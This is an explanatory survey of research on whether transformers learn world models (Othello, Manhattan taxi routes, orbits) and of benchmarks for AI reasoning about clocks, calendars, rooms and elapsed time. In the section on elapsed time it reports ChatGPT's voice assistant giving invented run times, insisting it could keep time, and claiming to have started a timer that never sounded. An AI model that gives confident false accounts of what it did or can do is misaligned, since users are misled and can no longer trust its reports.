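It is less clear how the network works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research post, reports evidence that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. According to the post, there is probably no single compact procedure behind these rules, though one has not been ruled out. Nanda had already found a neuron that seems to apply such a rule. It is active when three neighbouring squares on a particular diagonal are, in order, empty, occupied by the opponent and occupied by the player to move. This pattern makes the first square a legal move.

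This network seems to have learned the rule of Othello again for each part of the board, whereas a person who knows the game has one rule that applies everywhere. That doesn't prove it lacks a model of the board. A commenter on the post argued that a collection of local rules may be close to the best a network of this design can do, since it has only a few layers to compute everything in. A compiled program would look similar inside, because the processor runs a loop over every square as a long series of local checks. The details are also in doubt, because the follow-up post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested one specific theory of how the network works out which discs flip, and the theory failed. The post calls this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons apply readable rules.

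A network that learns separate local rules for each part of the board can be right almost everywhere but wrong in an area that rarely came into play in its training games, and its average score will barely show the error.

Networks that play games can learn more than local rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that Leela Chess Zero, a top chess engine, represents its own best future moves and in some positions relies on those representations to choose its current move. But Leela receives the whole board as input, and it is trained to win, which rewards looking ahead in a way that training to predict legal moves does not.

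### Two tests on a street with four junctions

Legal moves are weak evidence of a correct world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full.

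Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. Suppose a town has a single street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east, and a taxi starts at A. The routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The compression test checks this. A model fails if, for example, it allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second.

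The distinction test compares routes that end in different places. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. A check of the next turn can't distinguish them, because a taxi can go east or west from either junction. But a further "east, east" takes a taxi from B to D, whereas a taxi at C would run off the end of the street. A model with a correct map should allow that continuation after the first route and reject it after the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, proved in the 1950s, guarantees that in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, some sequence of moves separates any two states that really differ. That sequence may be long, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference.

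In practice, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A pair of routes to the same place scores 1 on compression if the model treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't. Distinction has two scores:

recall = real differences that the model makes ÷ all real differences

precision = real differences that the model makes ÷ all differences that the model makes

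### Taxis in Manhattan

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 junctions joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of turns, written as compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between points in real taxi records, another from the shortest routes after each street's length was randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

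The models did very well on ordinary measures. The shortest-path model gave the true shortest route 97% of the time for start and destination pairs that were not in its training data. The models did worse on the stricter tests.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
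| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told places apart almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time. The other two models did badly on both tests.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the models' routes implied. They sampled 6,400 journeys from the random-walk model, kept the junctions in their true positions and had a program add a false street only when a journey could not follow the real ones. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Because a model with a perfect map would also produce some false streets if it made occasional slips, they drew a comparison map from correct routes, with turns changed at random at the model's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

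Finally, the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, 8% when the chance was 10%, and zero when it was 50%. The sequences in its training data averaged about 40 tokens, so at 1% per turn roughly a third of routes would include a detour. That is close to the 31% that were invalid, so a single detour usually seems to have been enough to make a route invalid.

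The random-walk model did much better. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. The 74% fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn that the model gave the lowest probability.

### A good map and a weak position signal

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were far from recovering the street map. In September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* gave a different diagnosis for the random-walk model, based on its activations. The researchers found a direction in the activations for nearly every junction, and for 99.6% of junctions they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. When they changed the encoded position to a junction next to the destination, the model's next turn was the right one from that junction in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used a random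 junction's direction. Another representation worked as a compass pointing towards the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

The errors occurred because the model packs more than 4,500 junctions into a small part of its activation space, so the activation directions for different junctions overlap. When the signal for the true junction is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that exists only at that other junction. Most of these mix-ups are harmless, because junctions with similar activation directions tend to allow the same turns and the model can correct its position from the previous few steps.

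The position signal weakened most on journeys unlike those in training. Training journeys typically started 9 moves from the destination, but half of those in the map reconstruction started at least 32 moves away. The signal was weakest when a taxi had already made 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary journeys and 5.4% of those in the map reconstruction.

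This also changes what the compression test shows. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes to the same junction. The model placed both routes at the correct junction in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination further away cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still located the ends of the routes correctly. Vafa and colleagues' control could not have revealed this because it scattered errors at random, whereas a model that tracks its position incorrectly chooses turns that suit another junction.

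When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports the explanation that a weak position signal caused the errors, but more than a quarter of the journeys with detours still failed.

The original conclusion still holds for the shortest-path model. Its position was readable to the same standard at only 12.7% of junctions, and a probe recovered the correct next junction for 23.5% of legal turns, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk model. Yet the shortest-path model's directions were the shortest route 97% of the time, so someone comparing the two models on ordinary journeys might well have chosen the one with the worse map.

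### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a model does with its knowledge when it learns a new task. Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a trained model generalises from a few examples. On the street with four junctions, it would work as follows:

1. Label each junction 0 or 1 at random.
2. Give the model a small set of routes, each with the label of the junction where it ends, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to predict the label.
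3. Ask it for the labels of other routes.
4. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original model each time.

If the model sorts routes by where they end, two routes to B should get the same answer every time. A route to B and a route to C should get the same answer only about half the time, because their labels are independent. Unlike a probe of activations, this test doesn't depend on how the network stores the information.

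Vafa and colleagues ran almost this experiment, with up to five positions in a line. They tested a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from token to token. Both models predicted legal moves 100% of the time. On five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same place as the same and 0.68 for telling different places apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

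On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. But after both were fine-tuned to identify which colour had more discs, the trained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training had taught the model something useful about the board that the first score did not reflect. The models also tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. *World Modeling in Transformers* found a similar grouping of junctions and argues that it can exist alongside an accurate map.

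The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns planets. In the seventeenth century Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. It gives the force between a planet and its sun, with masses m₁ and m₂ and a distance r between them, as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

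In a larger test, software searched for a formula to fit the model's predicted forces and found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass, and not on distance. The same software recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked. The transformer seems to have predicted orbits without organising them in a way that made forces easy to learn.

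### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the 2025 experiment presented the data. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. After training, a linear probe of the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. If the probe covered the bins evenly, the typical error would be about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which would put a planet in the wrong orbit.

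The poor token map may not be the full explanation. The model predicted positions far more precisely than the map represents them, so it must have recovered finer information somewhere. The Othello results show that a linear probe can miss information that a network has and uses, and Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be stored in another form.

They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Newton's law needs only two of them. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt the time between observations and M the mass of the sun, then for short intervals

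r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

When the model could use only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the probe could now recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The 100-position model apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and used it to predict the next one. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the two-position model, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two.

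Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent forces. But their simulation was easier than the original, because every sun had the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. Their evidence also comes from probing for a quantity they already had in mind. It doesn't show that the short-context model could use the force in a new task, which the 2025 model failed to do.

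### From small models to large ones

In these experiments, next-token training sometimes produced a usable map and sometimes produced good predictions without one. The results can't show which happened in a large language model. The Manhattan models had no information except turns, while a large language model's training text includes street directories, neighbourhood descriptions and Newton's law.

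The effect of the training data may be the most useful result for larger models. Training on random walks produced a far better map than training on shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they applied their 2024 tests to Li's models. The model trained on random games did well on the tests and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at both. Expert players and taxi drivers avoid most bad moves and wrong turns, so their games and routes leave out much of what is possible.

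The datasets also differed in size, with 20 million random games and about 140,000 championship games. But quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model trained on shortest paths with simulated traffic had about 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest-path model and did no better on compression. Ordinary text resembles the championship games in one respect, since people mostly write about what they did and seldom about what they could have done instead.

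Some of the researchers tested general language models, although those models are now old. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed all the seats. The paper also tested whether models allow the same further clues after two different sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on that test, and the best score among eight models was 0.53. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

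In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times. They also gave a value labelled only "outcome" for 10 of those times and asked the models to predict the other outcomes. The outcome was the strength of the force, and most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence that the models could not use Newton's law, because the prompt did not mention force and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers as text. A fairer test would measure whether models recognise the law separately from whether they can do the arithmetic.

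### Testing an agent with detours

The shortest-path model's drop from 99% to 69% when it faced occasional detours is the clearest warning for anyone deploying an agent. Testing only ordinary journeys would not have revealed this drop. A better trial would introduce a change halfway through the task, such as a closed road, a cancelled booking or an item moved to another shelf, and measure how often the agent still succeeds. Long tasks need separate attention because the random-walk model's position signal was weakest late in journeys that still had far to go.

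An agent that has a good internal map but tracks its position unreliably might do better if the harness stated its location at every step, much as the researchers reinforced the taxi's position. A model like the shortest-path one would also need an external map or route planner.

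## Test questions about clocks, calendars and layouts

A language model that sends a traveller to the station an hour late may have misread a picture of a clock, put two trains in the wrong order or subtracted incorrectly. Researchers try to tell these mistakes apart with test questions. They describe or show the model something arranged in space or time, ask about it and score the answer. The model doesn't have to plan or carry out anything. Most of the detailed tests date from 2023 to 2025, and their scores are for models from those years. The main exception is clock reading, which has scores up to September 2026.

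### Invented facts about time

When a question concerns real events, a correct answer may come from memory. In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea football club's head coaches with their dates and asked who came before Pochettino. Gemini correctly answered Lampard, whose second spell ended in June 2023, although Potter's entry was next to Pochettino's. When the researchers replaced the names with codes and kept the dates, Gemini chose Potter's code.

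The main test uses codes instead of names for entities and relations. Software generates random networks of facts, where each fact gives a relation between two entities and the years it began and ended. A typical question is which entity "was the R17 of E69" in 1932. Because R17 has no meaning outside the test, a model can only use the facts in the prompt to work out the answer.

Fatemi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models were right about 90% of the time when asked for the date a relation began or ended, which a single fact contained. They scored only 24% to 36% when they had to put several entities in chronological order. GPT-4 scored 92% on questions about networks taken from Wikidata with the names removed, but 40% on networks in which every entity was linked to every other. This comparison doesn't completely isolate reasoning, because the Wikidata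 networks averaged about 25 facts and the fully linked ones about 620, so some errors may have come from failing to find the right facts in a long text.

The order of the facts also affected accuracy, although it doesn't change the correct answers. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46% with the facts in random order and 74% with them sorted by entity and then by start date. Gemini rose from 63% to 75%, and GPT-4 only from 61% to 63%. A harness can easily sort records before a model reads them, so this is worth trying with an agent that handles bookings or shift rotas.

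### Counting the days

Fatemi and colleagues scored date arithmetic separately, on 1,850 questions that supply all the necessary dates. The three models got 74% to 90% of time-zone questions right but only 14% to 16% of questions about durations. One of the duration questions reads, in short: Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, so how many days old was Stella when William was 400 days old? The steps are:

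1. From 16 December to 31 December 1999 is 15 days.
2. From there to 3 October 2000 is 277 days, because 2000 was a leap year.
3. Stella is therefore 292 days older, and the answer is 692.

A model that leaves out 29 February gets 691 days, one too few. Fatemi and colleagues list leap years as a frequent source of error, and 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers about durations and 25% of Gemini's were within a day of the correct answer. Models also commonly counted in the wrong direction. Asked for the number of months from February to October, a model sometimes answered four, the number from October to February.

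*TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test, combined ten existing sets of questions about time. GPT-4 scored 19.4 percentage points below people overall, but it matched their 100% on date arithmetic when the prompt included solved examples. One sample question is which month came two years and four months before March 1755. Counting in whole months avoids leap years and the unequal lengths of months, so a perfect score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can work out the length of a hotel stay.

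Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to do better at this. *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven models on pictures of whole-year calendars, asking for the weekday of dates such as Christmas, 21 November and the 153rd day of the year. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got 80% right, against 43% for GPT-4o and 14% for random guessing. The test had only 60 questions, but the gap is too wide to be luck. However, o1 may not have read the calendar, since a model that knows the year can calculate the weekday without looking at the grid.

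An agent that can call a calendar program doesn't need to count days itself, but it still has to give the program the right two dates.

### One clock face

Reading a clock takes a little arithmetic, but most of the work is visual. If the time is H hours and M minutes, and 12 counts as 0, the hands stand at these angles clockwise from the top:

hour hand = 30H + M/2 degrees

minute hand = 6M degrees

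At 12:20 the hour hand is at 10 degrees, just past the 12, and the minute hand is at 120 degrees, on the 4. If a model locates both hands correctly but mistakes each for the other, it answers 4:00. That is three hours and forty minutes off, even though the model got the angles and the arithmetic right. Checking whether the two hands agree would barely help, because at 4:00 each hand really is within 10 degrees of where the model thinks it is.

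This mistake appears in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns scanned cognitive assessments in which people draw a clock. In that case, the person had drawn two hands of similar length, so the clock was ambiguous. In another drawing, the hands pointed between numbers, and the model read 11:15 as 10:15.

Misreading the hour hand by one number on the dial makes the time wrong by an hour, while the same mistake with the minute hand makes it wrong by five minutes. The hour hand is also harder to read. The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but accuracy collapses when the tip stops short. An hour hand usually stops well inside the ring of numerals, so the model has to extend the hand's line to see where it points.

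In *Lost in Time*, from early 2025, Gemini 2.0 read 23% of 62 clocks exactly, and no other model reached 10%. Exact reading is a strict standard when it includes the second hand, but the models often got the hour wrong too. The three open models had average hour errors of 3.0 to 3.1 hours. Guessing the hour at random would also give an average error of 3 hours, because two times on a dial are at most 6 hours apart. On simple clocks set exactly on the hour, all seven models missed 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, while only one missed 12:00. Saxena and colleagues noticed that some models kept giving a default time.

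o1 read only 3 of the 62 clocks correctly, fewer than GPT-4o's 5. The difference is too small to mean anything, but o1's large advantage on calendars had disappeared. The extra reasoning apparently helped with counting days and did nothing for seeing the hands.

### ClockBench, from 2025 to 2026

The technologist Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces, 37 of which show impossible times. A model has to decide whether the time is possible and, if so, read it. Further questions involve adding time, turning a hand or changing time zone. People read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

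The best score was 39.4% by January 2026, according to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported a best score of 50.1% in April and contrasted it with another AI system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reported 66.7% in September.

The launch figure makes the improvement look larger than it was. On a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the same Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9%, probably because the scoring changed. The launch percentages correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of 143, the number with possible times, and the later ones to whole numbers out of 180. If the later scores do count all 180, a program that called every clock impossible would score 20.6%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fairer measure of the improvement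 is therefore the rise from 18.9% to 66.7% in about a year. That is still a large gain, but the best model gets a third of the clocks wrong, compared with about a tenth for people.

The same leaderboard is evidence that longer reasoning did not help models see. The version of Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while its reasoning version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. It isn't clear why the reasoning versions scored lower, and the pattern did not last. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 High as the top model in April. The published scores don't show whether the newer models see the hands better or have learned to check their first reading.

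### Rooms seen on video

It is also hard to separate seeing from reasoning in tests of spatial understanding. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices and factories. The questions include how many cabinets a room has, how far the keyboard is from the television, and which way to turn on a route. Close estimates of measurements get partial credit, so an estimate of 4.2 metres scores 0.7 if the true distance is 5 metres.

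People averaged 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower. The gap was much narrower on measurement questions, which people also find hard. On questions about arrangement and order, people scored between 94% and 100%.

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini to explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning and the rest to perception or language. In one case, the camera panned right from a bed to a window. Gemini said a person who had walked from the door to the bed should turn right to face the window, but the correct turn was left. Gemini had recognised the objects but followed the camera's movement instead of the walker's.

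A model's account of its own answer may not describe how it reached that answer, so the 71% is a rough figure. Another experiment gives firmer evidence. Gemini correctly answered 46% of questions about which object was nearer when it had only the video, and 56% when it first drew its own map of the room on a 10×10 grid. With the true map on the same grid, it scored 66%, and with a finer true map, 78%. A model given the true map doesn't have to work out the layout from the video, so the improvement shows how much accuracy it lost at that step. The 22% of answers that were still wrong with the finer map must have some other cause.

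Gemini's own maps got the distance between neighbouring objects right to within one square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply for objects further apart. A model like this might correctly identify what is on the desk but misjudge where the desk is relative to the door.

### The same puzzle in pictures and in text

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, separated seeing from reasoning by giving models the same puzzles as pictures and as text. Their test, SPACE, adapts 15 tasks from research on people and animals, most of which can be shown as either a picture or a grid of characters. Mental rotation and two other tasks became much easier as text, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider the two versions of the tasks below closely matched.

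| Task | People, pictures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pictures | People, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target items among others | 95.0% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Repeat the order in which blocks lit up | 100.0% | 56.5% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Combine two grids of dots by a rule | 98.0% | 48.0% | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| Say where an object is from another viewpoint | 80.0% | 21.8% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
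| Find the way through a maze | not tested | 2.2% | not tested | 10.0% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first four tasks and 0% on the maze. Claude had almost no difficulty with the text versions of the block and dot tasks, so most of its trouble with the picture versions came from reading the pictures. Changing viewpoint was hard both as text and as a picture. The maze was harder still, even though Claude could see all of it, which suggests that Claude had trouble with planning as well as seeing.

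Using text instead of pictures did not improve results on the larger-scale tasks either. After a walk through a simulated environment, GPT-4o chose the correct direction to a landmark from four options 32% of the time with pictures and 29% with text. People scored 83% with pictures but dropped to 67% with text, because a long series of character grids is hard for a person to follow.

These results all come from models released by 2024, and ClockBench shows how quickly scores can go out of date. The method of testing the same task with images and with text should stay useful for longer. If an agent fails with a photograph of a warehouse but succeeds with a written list of shelf positions, its owner knows to supply the list.

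### Thinking longer and using tools

When Yang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, Gemini's average on VSI-Bench fell by about 4 points. Its estimates of room and object sizes worsened most. The same instruction slightly raised its score on a general test of video understanding. Current models may not have this weakness, because training a model to reason, as OpenAI did with o1, is different from prompting an older model to reason aloud. But reasoning in words can't recover a detail that the model never extracted from the picture.

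Code tools could help with that, because a program can enlarge part of an image or measure an angle. The newest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (published 6 November 2026), which asked models 161 questions about scientific images and let them run code and inspect the images closely. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Models often answered wrongly even after long inspection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, at 60%. The questions also require scientific knowledge, so not all the errors are visual. Still, the results show that models can misread images even when they use tools heavily.

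### Do patched errors come back?

Critics such as Gary Marcus argue that developers fix the failures people publicise, but the same weakness then turns up in another form. Ramakrishnan and colleagues quote a related warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that people who see an AI system do one task tend to overestimate its ability at similar ones. On this view, better clock scores might mean only that newer models trained on more clocks.

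Image generators still tend to draw clocks showing 10:10, a tendency that comes from their training data. Advertisers usually set watches to that time because it looks attractive. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt didn't specify a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models got all three right in only 34% of images. Describing the positions of the hands didn't help, but including a drawing of a dial as a reference raised the figure to 75%.

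That failure is in drawing clocks, and the same study contains some evidence that models have become better at reading them. Cazzaniga used two AI readers to check 1,799 images and reports that they agreed on 96% to 97% of individual dials. Two models can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but models that were guessing the hour would not agree that often. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the clocks its own system draws. Researchers would have had little reason to trust models from early 2025 to read the clocks in either study.

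So the clock scores are unlikely to come from a patch for a few famous pictures, particularly as Safar has released only a small part of ClockBench's data. But the skill behind them could still be limited to clocks. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* predicts the same errors on compasses, speedometers and pressure gauges, wherever a needle stops short of its scale. Giving those dials to the models that have improved most on clocks would be a good test of the critics' claim. Anyone who wants an agent to read a pressure gauge should first test it on photographs of the gauge it will be reading.

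## Keeping track of elapsed time

The TikTok comedian Husk asked ChatGPT's voice assistant to time him while he ran a mile. He told it to stop after a few seconds, and it said he had taken more than ten minutes. When he objected, it replied that it was giving him the real time (Landymore, *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*). The podcast host Laurie Segall then showed the video to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He called it a "known issue" and said it might be another year "before something like that works well" (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time*, 10 April 2026). Husk played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT, which insisted that it could keep time. It then timed another mile, which also ended almost immediately, at 7 minutes and 42 seconds (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer*).

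Measuring elapsed time requires two clock readings and a subtraction. Altman said the voice model had no tool that could start a timer, so it apparently had neither reading. It instead produced 7 minutes 42 seconds, a plausible mile time for an amateur runner.

The assistant couldn't give the right answer without the tool, but that doesn't explain why it answered at all. It may have done so partly out of the habit that Collins and Thorne call the response imperative. The model also had false information about its own abilities, which is a failure of situational awareness. Phone assistants have set timers for years, so much of the text about voice assistants probably describes assistants that can set them.

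Even with access to a clock, a language model can't time a countdown on its own, because it doesn't run between messages. A separate program has to count the minutes and then sound the alarm or start the model again. *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, an article in Tom's Guide, describes a reporter who asked ChatGPT for a ten-minute timer while baking cookies. ChatGPT confirmed that it had started one, but half an hour later no alarm had sounded.

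OpenAI replaced the voice model on 8 July 2026. The old one responded only after the user stopped speaking. The new one processes sound continuously, even while it talks, and can decide many times a second whether to speak, listen or call a tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) credits this design with "a better sense of time". That is plausible for short pauses, since silence now presumably reaches the model as input, and longer silences make longer inputs. But the announcement doesn't mention a timer. Husk tried the new model within a day of its release, but with a question about spelling, not timing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that he asked how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and the model answered two. The correct answer is four.

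Since September, developers have been able to build on the same model and let it delegate actions to other models and tools, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). They could presumably connect it to a clock. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's own voice assistant can now time a run.

### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

An agent that plans its work also needs to estimate how long each step will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested this with 68 short tasks, including writing code, summarising and answering questions. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open ones, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need for a task before doing it. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

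The paper's headline finding, that forecasts were 4 to 7 times too long, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but only 0.55 times for OLMo and 0.78 times for Qwen. GPT-5's forecasts tended to be longer for tasks that took longer, with a correlation of 0.55, while OLMo's and Qwen's had no significant relationship to the actual times.

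A model has little chance of getting the scale right because its speed depends on things that aren't in the prompt, such as where it runs. Garikaparthi estimates that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over the internet and 20 seconds on a home computer. Some companies also offer the same model at more than one speed.

A model that doesn't know its speed could still know which of two tasks will take longer. On randomly chosen pairs, accuracy was nearly perfect. Garikaparthi considered those pairs too easy and selected 26 harder ones, including 11 in which the task labelled as more difficult actually finished first. GPT-5 chose correctly on 2 of the 11, or 18%. If it had been guessing, the probability of getting two or fewer right would have been

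(1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2¹¹ ≈ 3.3%

Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. It probably does, but the result is weaker evidence of a practical problem than it seems. The other three models scored 45% to 55% on these pairs, and if all four had been guessing, the chance that at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 was about 12%. The test also included only pairs that broke the rule that harder tasks take longer, and the near-perfect scores on random pairs suggest that the rule usually works. In one published example, a "hard" piece of caching code took 9.4 seconds and a "medium" logic puzzle took 10.1, so a scheduler that confused the two would lose less than a second.

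The models' estimates after finishing tasks are more worrying. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. In a separate set of six longer jobs, where the models used tools to build a web page or debug a project, it estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 10 minutes. Its estimate was lower even though these tasks took about 75 times as long.

Garikaparthi argues that software that supplies timestamps will not be enough and that models need training on timing or a different architecture. But the after-task experiment withheld timestamps, so it can't show what a model would do with them.

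### Asked to work for an hour

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested newer agents that could check a clock. The benchmark measures three skills separately: working for a requested time, forecasting how long a task will take, and estimating afterwards how long it took. The better-known time horizons from the research organisation METR instead use the time a task takes a person as a measure of its difficulty.

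The 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include exam questions, programming, slide editing and reproducing research. The main experiments compared Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's Claude Code harness, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex. For tasks that provided no tools, such as the exam questions, the researchers added a clock that the agent could call.

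For the first skill, the prompt ended with an instruction to work on the task for "a full" number of minutes or hours and complete it as well as possible. Each agent did each task in three fresh sessions, each with a different requested time, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest requested time for any task was 60 hours. Nothing forced the agent to stop at the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that lasted twice as long as the task's longest requested time. A timer outside the agent's environment recorded how long each run lasted, so the agent could read the time but not change the record.

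Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured the error as a ratio:

deviation = the larger of (actual ÷ requested) and (requested ÷ actual)

An agent asked to work for 60 minutes has a deviation of 2 if it stops after either 30 or 120 minutes. The table gives the geometric mean of the deviation over all runs, and "on time" means within 5% of the requested time.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
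|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The slope measures how strongly an agent responds to a change in the request. It compares runs of the same task, because the longer requests mostly went to harder tasks, which would have taken longer anyway. If the slope is b, then multiplying the request by k multiplies the runtime by kᵇ. A task's longest request was typically 16 times its shortest, which gives

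Fable 5.1: 16^0.24 ≈ 1.9

GPT-5.6 Sol: 16^0.58 ≈ 5.0

GPT-6 Astra: 16^0.90 ≈ 12.1

Suppose all three agents worked for exactly 5 minutes when asked to work for 5. If they were asked to work for 80 minutes on the same task, Fable would work for about 10 minutes, Sol for 25 and Astra for 60.

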